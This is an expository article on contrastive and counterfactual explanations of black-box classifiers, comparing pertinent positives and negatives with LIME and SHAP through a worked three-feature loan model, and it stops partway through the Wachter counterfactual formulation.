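# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers: pertinent positives and negatives compared with LIME and SHAP

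## Explaining a single decision of a black-box classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples, and the rule is often too large for anyone to read. A black box is a model that people use without reading its inner workings. Explaining one of its decisions means making clear why a particular input received its class. Attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, divide the model's output among the features of the input. Counterfactual explanations describe a minimally changed input that the classifier puts in a different class. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the contrastive explanations method, which lists present features that suffice for the class and absent features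 that must stay absent for the input to keep that class. These methods can pick out different features for the same decision, and which method explains it best depends partly on what the person asking wanted to know.

### Scores, boundaries and access

Write an input as x₀, a list of p feature values. A classifier computes a score for every class; in the notation of Dhurandhar and colleagues, Pred(x₀) is the vector of these scores. They may be probabilities, or the unnormalised numbers (logits) that a neural network converts into probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score:

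t₀ = argmaxᵢ [Pred(x₀)]ᵢ

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. A small step across it changes the class, so two applicants with almost the same data can get opposite decisions, and two very different applicants can get the same one. The class alone does not show how close an input is to the boundary. With two classes, a classifier predicts the same class whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

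A local explanation covers one decision rather than the whole model. It can be short even when the model is very large, because only a few features may matter near a given input. However, it may not hold for a different input.

Explanation methods are also limited by their access to the model. With query access, one can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just the class. An outside auditor of a bank rarely has more than this. A developer who has the network itself can also compute the gradient, whose partial derivatives ∂[Pred(x)]ᵢ/∂xⱼ give the rate at which the score of class i rises as feature j increases slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all p derivatives. Someone with query access has to estimate them by changing one feature slightly at a time, which takes p + 1 queries. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 785 queries for a single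 step of a search. If the model returns only the class, most of those queries return the same label and give no information about the slope. Some models have no useful gradient. The output of a decision tree is constant except where it jumps, and a yes/no feature cannot be increased slightly.

### Why this rather than that?

The view that an explanation needs a contrast comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen asked why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve untouched, but a poor one if the alternative was to eat some other fruit in the garden. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has the underlying form "Why P in contrast to other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that the context usually supplies. He thought Bengt Hannson had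 first made the point, in unpublished work that circulated in 1974.

His medical example shows how much an explanation depends on X. A mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if someone asks why the same man has paresis just after learning that every member of his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, the question has no answer, even though his medical history hasn't changed.

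An explanation needs a relation of relevance between the answer and the fact being explained, as well as a contrast class. Hannson proposed that an answer is good if, given that answer, the probability of the fact is higher than the average probability of the members of the contrast class. Van Fraassen replied with an old counterexample. People who take vitamin C almost always recover from a cold, so by Hannson's test the vitamin explains the recovery, even if it has no effect on colds. Relevance is easier to test in a classifier, since anyone with query access can change a feature and see whether the output changes.

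Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) treats explaining something as giving its cause. In the question "Why P rather than Q?", it calls P the fact and Q the foil, terms that have become standard. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events leading up to not-Q. David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition, which required only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis's example was his 1979 visit to Monash University. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton's *Making a Difference* objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton's explanation therefore includes both the Monash invitation and the absence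 of one from Oxford.

Lipton conceded that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith, who has paresis, and Jones, who does not. It fits less well when one asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. A rejected applicant who asks why the lender did not approve the loan has the same difficulty, because there is only one application and one decision. But Lipton also held that comparing Smith with Jones is often a stand-in for the comparison people really want, between Smith and Smith as he would have been without the disease. Nobody can observe Smith without the disease, but with a classifier one can approximate this kind of comparison by editing the application and running the model again.

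Lipton also described a difficulty with asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. This is reasoning backwards, and such questions tend to be vague. If Johnson had not won the race, we can't tell what would have gone differently beforehand. Likewise, many different applications would have led to approval, so a method that returns one of them has to choose. It usually looks for the smallest change, which requires a definition of "smallest".

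### From philosophy to computer science

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature to the people who build explanation software. It surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. People also select one or two causes from a great many, find causes more satisfying than statistical relationships, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. Miller therefore distinguishes attribution from explanation. Attribution is extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them, which he considers only part of explaining it.

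Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies arthropods by a few body features. In his simplified table, a fly has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, two wings and no stinger. A beetle differs from the fly only in having two eyes, so the answer to "Why a fly rather than a beetle?" is the number of eyes. A bee has five eyes like the fly, but it has four wings and a stinger, so the answer to "Why a fly rather than a bee?" has to mention the number of wings and the absence of a stinger. A full list of causes would include the six legs, but they don't help answer either question.

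Much of the evidence that people want such answers is philosophical argument, though Miller also reports experiments. In one, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Their gaze followed the path that the ball would have taken. This supports the claim that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes, but the experiment did not test what they want from software. Lim and Dey provide more relevant evidence from user studies of context-aware applications, where "Why not ...?" was a common question.

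Van Bouwel and Weber dispute that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people who are merely curious often ask about a plain fact and want an unbroken causal story, whereas surprise prompts contrastive questions. A foil can also be too broad. According to Miller, Lipton showed that explaining why P rather than not-P means giving all the causes of P. In a model with only two classes, the foil is the negation of the fact, so naming it narrows the question much less than it does for flies, beetles and bees.

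Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, then tried to make the notion precise using structural causal models, in which equations fix the value of each variable from the values of others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had defined an actual cause in such a model. Roughly, it is a set of events, none of them irrelevant, that occurred along with the outcome and would have prevented it had they gone differently. Miller extended the definition to two kinds of contrast. In a counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", the foil Q is hypothetical. In a bi-factual question, "Why P but Q?", Q actually happened, to someone else or at another time. He applied the model to classification and planning, and acknowledged that such a model can be shown to be internally consistent but not proved correct.

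When he wrote, Miller knew of no work on the bi-factual question in artificial intelligence. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, address a version of it for description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and rules. In their example, a company hires Alice and turns down Bob. Both are qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics, and the hiring rule requires expertise in AI. Bob wants to know why the company hired her and not him. Mahmood and colleagues argue that separate explanations of her success and his failure would leave him to work out the difference himself. Their method derives that difference from rules that can be inspected, which a black box does not provide. Methods for black-box classifiers mostly address questions about a single person, with a hypothetical foil.

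The field uses its terms loosely, so foils need to be distinguished from counterfactual explanations. A foil is an outcome, such as approval. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that would have led to that outcome, such as the same application with lower debt. Miller complained that terms in this area rest on authors' intuitions, but then described "pertinent positives and negatives" as a name for foils. This contradicts his own definition of a foil, because pertinent positives and negatives are sets of features, not outcomes.

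### Pertinent positives and negatives

The two terms come from medicine and criminology. Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent positive as a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient to justify the classification, and a pertinent negative as a factor whose absence is necessary for it. They describe a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but without sputum or chills. The diagnosis will most likely be flu and not pneumonia. Cough, cold and fever fit both diseases, so it is the absence of sputum and chills that decides between them. (As clinical advice the rule is crude, since flu often brings chills too, but the form of the reasoning is clear.)

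The three symptoms present in the example, a cough, a cold and a fever, also fit pneumonia. They suffice for flu only if everything else is treated as absent during the test, so that the patient has these three symptoms and nothing more. Computing such an explanation therefore requires a base value for each feature, which stands for "absent" or "no signal". In the black-and-white digit images that Dhurandhar and colleagues use, the base value is the black of an empty pixel.

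Explaining a decision by features whose presence suffices and features whose absence matters also has a precedent in philosophy. Miller recounts Germund Hesslow's example of a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. For Hesslow, the cigarette explains the fire because dropping one in the other barns would have burned them too, and because this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first condition, since the other barns contain oxygen and did not burn. The first condition is a form of sufficiency and the second of necessity, and methods for explaining classifiers differ in which of the two they test.

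### The computational work up to 2018

Programs that take contrastive questions are older than the current interest in them. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could already enter "Why didn't you do X?". For learned classifiers, the main steps came within a few years:

- In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost explained a document's class by a minimal set of words whose removal would change it.
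- In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input.
- In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which shares out the output by a rule from game theory.
- Also in 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for people to understand and contest automated decisions without opening the black box.
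- In 2018 the contrastive explanations method joined pertinent positives to pertinent negatives.

### A lender's model with three features

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences between these methods easy to see. Suppose that a lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: L for late payments in the past, D for high debt, and G for a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so 0 is the base value. The model rejects an applicant who has late payments or high debt and has no guarantor. With 1 for "reject" and 0 for "approve", the rule is

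f(L, D, G) = (L or D) and not G

or, in arithmetic, f = (L + D − L·D)·(1 − G). Eight kinds of applicant are possible, and eight queries would reveal the whole model:

| L | D | G | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (reject) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (reject) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (reject) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (approve) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (approve) |
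| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (approve) |

One applicant has late payments, high debt and no guarantor (L = 1, D = 1, G = 0). The model outputs 1, and the lender rejects her application. The fact is the rejection and the foil is approval. Which of the three features explain the decision? She has both late payments and high debt, although the rule requires only one of them. The rule also depends on the guarantor feature, but her application has no guarantor for an explanation to cite.

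## Sharing out the score among features: LIME and SHAP

An attribution gives the rejected applicant a number for each of her three features, positive if the feature raised her score for rejection and negative if it lowered it. She can rank the features by these numbers or add the numbers up for any group of features. In SHAP, they sum to the difference between her score and a reference score.

Attribution also works when either of two features would be enough for rejection. The model would still reject her if only the late payments or only the debt were removed, so changing one feature at a time suggests that neither matters. Dividing the score between the features can credit both. A mathematical argument for SHAP is that its way of dividing the score is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

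LIME and SHAP produce explanations of the same form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that both replace the model f, for one input, by a simple sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢz′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the value when every feature is missing. The methods differ in how they compute φᵢ and in what they substitute for a missing feature.

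### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a complicated decision boundary may look nearly straight close to a single input. LIME needs only query access, and it works in five steps:

1. It translates the input x into a list x′ of ones and zeros that a person can understand. For a text, each entry records whether a word occurs. For an image, each entry records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. The classifier itself may use quite different features.
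2. It makes N altered copies of x′. Each copy keeps a random selection of the ones and sets the rest to 0.
3. It turns each copy z′ back into an ordinary input z and queries the classifier for f(z).
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to x, using the proximity kernel πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and the kernel width σ determines how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear model g to the weighted results, with at most K non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation.

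In general form, LIME looks for the model g, within a class G of models simple enough to read, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how poorly g approximates f near x. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues used the weighted squared error, Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². They set the complexity penalty Ω to zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

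To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any product review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A greedy procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. The applicant's late payments and debt pose the same problem.

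Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so it learned to recognise snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that attributions can expose a model that relies on the wrong feature, although the experiment didn't test whether another kind of explanation would have worked as well.

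For the lender's model, the features are already ones and zeros, and the applicant is (L, D, G) = (1, 1, 0). LIME as described above only switches off what is present, so it can change L and D but never G. It sees four inputs, all without a guarantor, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5L + 0.5D

G gets no coefficient because it never varied. The fit also gives the applicant a score of 1.25 although the model outputs 1, so LIME's numbers need not add up to the model's output.

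Suppose instead that the samples cover all eight possible inputs equally. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. For L this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and D gets the same. For G it is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the fit becomes

g = 0.5 + 0.25L + 0.25D − 0.75G

The guarantor is now the most important feature. Its coefficient is negative because having a guarantor lowers the score for rejection. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and the explanation lists "no fatigue" as evidence against the diagnosis. Under their sampling rule, LIME can find such an item only if the list x′ has an entry for "no fatigue" that counts as present.

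### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, takes its rule from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in profit on arrival. An employee's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

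φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. M is the total number of members, and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

To explain a classifier, one treats the features as members and lets v(S) be the output when only the features in S are known. However, a classifier usually can't run with missing values, so something has to fill the gaps. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline input. Late payments, high debt and a guarantor are all absent at the all-zero baseline, where the model outputs 0. In three of the six possible orders L arrives before D, raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets a credit of 1. In the other three the output is already 1 and L adds nothing. Its average is 0.5, and D's is the same. The applicant's value of G is 0, which is also its baseline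 value, so adding G never changes anything:

0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1

G gets exactly 0, although adding a guarantor would reverse the decision.

One can also average over a background distribution, which is a set of reference inputs that supply values for the missing features. Suppose that the three features are independent and that each is 1 half the time. The average output is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, since three quarters of applicants have late payments or high debt and half of all applicants have no guarantor. As SHAP fills in the applicant's actual values, the expected output becomes:

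| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| L = 1 | 0.5 |
| D = 1 | 0.5 |
| G = 0 | 0.75 |
| L = 1, D = 1 | 0.5 |
| L = 1, G = 0 | 1 |
| D = 1, G = 0 | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

With three features, the fraction in Shapley's formula is 1/3 when a feature arrives first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that can precede it when it arrives second. This gives

φ_L = (1/3)(0.125) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(0.25) + (1/3)(0) = 1/12

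φ_G = (1/3)(0.375) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/3)(0.5) = 11/24

By symmetry D also gets 1/12, and the sum is 0.375 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 11/24 = 1.

The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations, but the guarantor gets no credit with the all-zero baseline and more than five times the credit of late payments with the background distribution. The all-zero baseline compares her with someone who has no late payments, no high debt and, like her, no guarantor, so the guarantor can't account for any difference between them. The background distribution compares her with applicants in general, half of whom have a guarantor. Both calculations therefore contain a contrast, even though nobody has named a foil. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the same point, that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense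 only once one has specified what the input should have been instead.

The coding of a feature can also change the SHAP values. If the lender recorded "no guarantor" as 1 and kept an all-zero baseline, the baseline applicant would have a guarantor. SHAP would then give L and D 1/6 each and the missing guarantor 2/3. Chen, Covert and colleagues give a similar example, in which recoding gender in an equivalent linear model changes its attribution from 0 to −10. Recoding the baseline too, so that it still describes the same person, removes the problem.

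| Method | Starting value | L | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, switching off only what is present | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Linear fit over all eight inputs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| SHAP, all-zero baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP, all-zero baseline, "no guarantor" coded as 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| SHAP, independent features | 0.375 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

G has opposite signs in the second and last rows because the coefficient of −0.75 describes the effect of having a guarantor, while SHAP's 11/24 describes the effect of this applicant not having one. Multiplying each coefficient of the linear fit by the difference between her value and the average value of 0.5 gives 1/8 each for L and D and 3/8 for G. These add up to 0.625, the same total that SHAP divides. The shares differ from SHAP's because the linear fit leaves out interactions between features, whereas SHAP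 divides them among the features.

### The axioms and what they fix

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its attribution doesn't fall.

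Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties. Peyton Young proved a similar theorem for games in 1985, but he also required symmetry, which means that members who contribute equally must get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry was redundant here.

This was a mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that also works for the lender. We fix one order, say L, then D, then G, and credit each feature only with the change it makes in that order. With the all-zero baseline, L gets 1 and the others get 0. This division has all three properties, but it gives late payments the whole credit because they come first. Symmetry is needed to force an equal split between late payments and debt.

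Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, supplied the full proofs missing from the original paper and confirmed that the theorem needs symmetry. He also found that the formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the wrong weights, which make the attributions in a small example add up to 1 instead of 2. The uniqueness result held after he corrected the formula and restricted symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates an older version of the theorem, which characterises the Shapley value by four axioms: efficiency (the shares add up to the total), anonymity (renaming the members doesn't change their shares), linearity (shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares) and dummy (a member who contributes nothing gets nothing).

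The repaired result is still a strong argument for SHAP over an arbitrary division. But it applies to a given function v, and the axioms don't determine which v to use; all the SHAP rows in the lender table satisfy them. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that because v can be built in many ways, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to prefer one attribution method. They proved a separate uniqueness theorem for the fixed-baseline version, using axioms about the model itself, but one still has to choose the baseline.

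They also defended that choice as useful flexibility. A rejected loan applicant may care only about features she can change. If the baseline uses her own age, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only the other features. The drawback is that someone has to choose a baseline and readers have to keep it in mind.

### SHAP as a regression, and how to compute it fast

Lundberg and Lee also showed that Shapley values solve a weighted regression of the kind that LIME uses. There is no complexity penalty, the loss is again squared error, and the weight of a set with |z′| of the M features present is

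π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces g to match the starting value and the model's output exactly. In the lender example the other six sets all have weight 1/3, and the regression gives the same 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as the average over orders.

With more features the weights become uneven. For ten features, a set with one or nine features present has weight 0.1, while a set with five has about 0.0014. LIME's kernel gives the most weight to inputs close to the original, but SHAP also relies on inputs in which nearly every feature has been replaced. These may be far from the applicant, even though SHAP is explaining a single decision.

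Kernel SHAP uses this regression to estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, and it works with query access. In tests on two decision trees with 200 repetitions, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer queries than the older sampling method for similar accuracy, and that LIME's values could differ markedly from the Shapley values. They also asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone but 2 for both together. Shapley's rule splits the 2 equally, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. This supports SHAP as a model of how people divide credit, but the study did not test whether people wanted explanations that divide credit.

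Exact computation quickly becomes impractical because M features form 2ᴹ sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which uses the model's internal structure to compute exact Shapley values for decision trees and collections of trees in polynomial time. It has no sampling error and, for models of moderate size, is several orders of magnitude faster than methods that only query the model.

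For neural networks, Deep SHAP applies Shapley's rule layer by layer. It is fast, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that it can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. For the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives the third feature 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two features first, and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. The Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases.

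### Values for missing features: conditional or interventional

SHAP can draw missing values from a background distribution in two ways, which can give different results when features are correlated. Conditional values come from reference inputs that agree with the known features. For example, if an applicant is known to have high debt, SHAP draws her late payments from people with high debt. Interventional values come from the whole background, regardless of the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. In the lender example the features are independent, so the two methods give the same result.

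Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their example is a model that copies one yes/no feature, x₁, and ignores another, x₂, which always equals x₁. For an input with both equal to 1, the conditional version gives each feature 1/4, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. The interventional version gives x₁ the full 1/2 and x₂ nothing. They hold that an explanation of an algorithm concerns how its output responds to changes in its inputs, whatever the causal relations among those features in the outside world.

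Conditional values are also hard to estimate from limited data. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that if every value in an input is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the whole input, and all features get equal credit. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 people with diabetes. The model gave zero weight to seven of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave all seven some credit.

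Interventional values are also flawed, because mixing features from different people can create impossible inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) repeats the argument that these values can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and criticizes them for ignoring how changing one feature may change another in the real world. Its alternative uses causal knowledge to separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect effects. Someone with only query access to a model would have to get this knowledge elsewhere.

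Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values. Setting the top features to their averages, one after another, lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the features were ranked by interventional values. This result follows almost directly from the formula, because for a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

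In their more informative genetic example, they took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. A scientist looking for causes may want that, but an applicant asking about the lender's model presumably wants to know what the model used.

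The two camps also disagree about how to interpret credit for an unused feature when auditors check a model for discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi warned that it could make an auditor believe that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. Chen, Janizek and colleagues thought it could help reveal that a model relies on a forbidden feature indirectly, through correlated features.

### Sensitivity to sampling, kernel width and background

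LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not overlook. Taking more samples reduces the random variation but requires more queries. Later researchers have proposed stabilised variants.

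More samples don't remove the effect of the kernel width. In the lender example, take the four inputs without a guarantor and let the squared distance D² be the number of features switched off. A very wide kernel gives L and D 0.5 each, σ = 1 gives them 0.27 each, and σ = 0.5 gives them only 0.02 each. The values fall because the only one of these four inputs that the model approves is two changes away from the applicant, and a narrow kernel gives it almost no weight. If the samples cover all eight inputs, a narrow kernel gives L and D almost nothing and G nearly −1. Each result describes the model correctly at a different distance from the applicant, but LIME's objective doesn't determine which distance she should care about.

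Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. They also noted that listing which patches are visible or hidden can't explain a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tone. Measuring the fit can reveal a poor linear approximation, but a good fit doesn't show that the neighbourhood width or the features were well chosen.

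SHAP is most sensitive to the background. Chen and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review that the choice of baseline heavily influences the attributions. A truly neutral baseline may not exist, so people commonly average over many. The scale of the output also matters. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that an attribution's sign, and even which feature came first, could change depending on whether they explained the same model's probability, log-odds or final yes/no decision. An attribution is hard to interpret without knowing its background and output scale.

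### Use in 2025 and 2026

People still use both methods despite these problems. According to van Batenburg, the SHAP paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, count SHAP and LIME among the field's influential methods. They also report demonstrations that a model's owner can hide discrimination by making both methods produce explanations that look fair.

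Some recent work uses attributions to study a model's behaviour over many decisions rather than to explain one person's result. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tracks changes in the distribution of SHAP values before anyone knows which predictions were correct. It still describes the choice between conditional and interventional values as controversial.

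Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses Shapley values to test for unequal treatment. A lender's model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that approval rates are equal overall. Ferrara trains a second classifier to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. If it does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently. The choice of background also matters here, because conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that reveals someone's group even if the model never uses that feature.

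## Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have got the rejected applicant her loan, whereas attributions divide up her score. In her case, the model would have approved her if she had had a guarantor and nothing else had changed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender who turns down someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000.

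They argue that people who receive an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a different one next time, and that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. A large neural network can have more than ten million parameters, too many for any applicant to follow. A counterfactual only connects the decision to facts about the applicant. If she does have a guarantor, she knows which entry in the lender's records to dispute. If the records are right, she knows to look for one before she applies again. The lender also doesn't have to publish its model.

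Anyone with query access to the classifier can also check a counterfactual with a single query, because it is based on the classifier's actual output rather than on a linear approximation like LIME's. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, consider this truthfulness an advantage over every method that relies on an approximation.

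Explaining a loan decision with a counterfactual does not require knowing what causes people to repay their loans. Wachter and colleagues adapted a condition from the theory of knowledge: a fact q explains someone's belief in p if the person would stop believing p if q were false. If someone believes a stranger is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the belief, although it has nothing to do with whether she deserves trust. In the same way, a counterfactual can explain a classifier's output even if the classifier is wrong about the world.

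### Removing words until the class changes

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, had already explained single decisions through changes to the input in 2014. Their problem came from online advertising, where firms use classifiers to keep their advertisements off pages with adult content. For one such page, they defined an explanation as a set of words that meets three conditions:

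- All the words occur on the page.
- Removing all of them changes the class.
- Removing only some of them does not.

The last condition makes the set minimal, but a different set with fewer words may also exist. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical, since a page with 100 different words has 161,700 sets of three. Martens and Provost therefore used a best-first search:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the new class and score. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation.
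2. Among the other sets tried so far, take the one that moved the score furthest towards the other class.
3. Add each remaining word to it in turn, and query the classifier again.
4. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found, and go back to step 2.

For a linear model, no explanation is smaller than the first one this search finds, because the search removes words in order of their contribution to the score, and no smaller set of words could lower the score as much. For other models, the first explanation may not be the smallest. In the lender example, removing late payments or debt alone leaves the output at 1, so step 1 doesn't show that the two matter jointly. The search still finds the pair because there is nothing else to try, but it might miss such a pair among hundreds of words.

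This method would never find the guarantor, because it only removes what is present. Martens and Provost set aside the question of why a page was not classified as adult. Often the only answer is that the page contained none of the many word combinations that would have changed its class.

They tested the search on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, it explained 84% of the test pages for a linear classifier. The smallest explanations averaged 15 words, and finding one took about three seconds. For a nonlinear classifier it explained 82%, with an average of 11 words, but took almost three minutes because each query was slower. Listing the linear model's highest-weighted words was much less useful, because it took more than 2,000 of them to explain even half the pages. The explanations also exposed mistakes in the data. For some pages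 that people had labelled harmless, the explanation was a long list of explicit terms, which suggests that the classifier was right.

### The Wachter formulation

An income or an exam score can rise or fall by any amount, so removal isn't enough for such features. Wachter and colleagues instead looked for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalizes outputs that miss y′, λ sets how heavily that penalty counts, and d is the distance between x and x′. The search adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit fixed data. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

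For the lender's model, let y′ be 0 (approve) and let d count the features that change:

| Altered application | Changes | Output | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Clear late payments or debt, but not both | 1 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| Add a guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear late payments and debt | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If λ is below 1, leaving the application unchanged minimizes the objective, so the result explains nothing. Once λ exceeds 1, adding a guarantor minimizes it.

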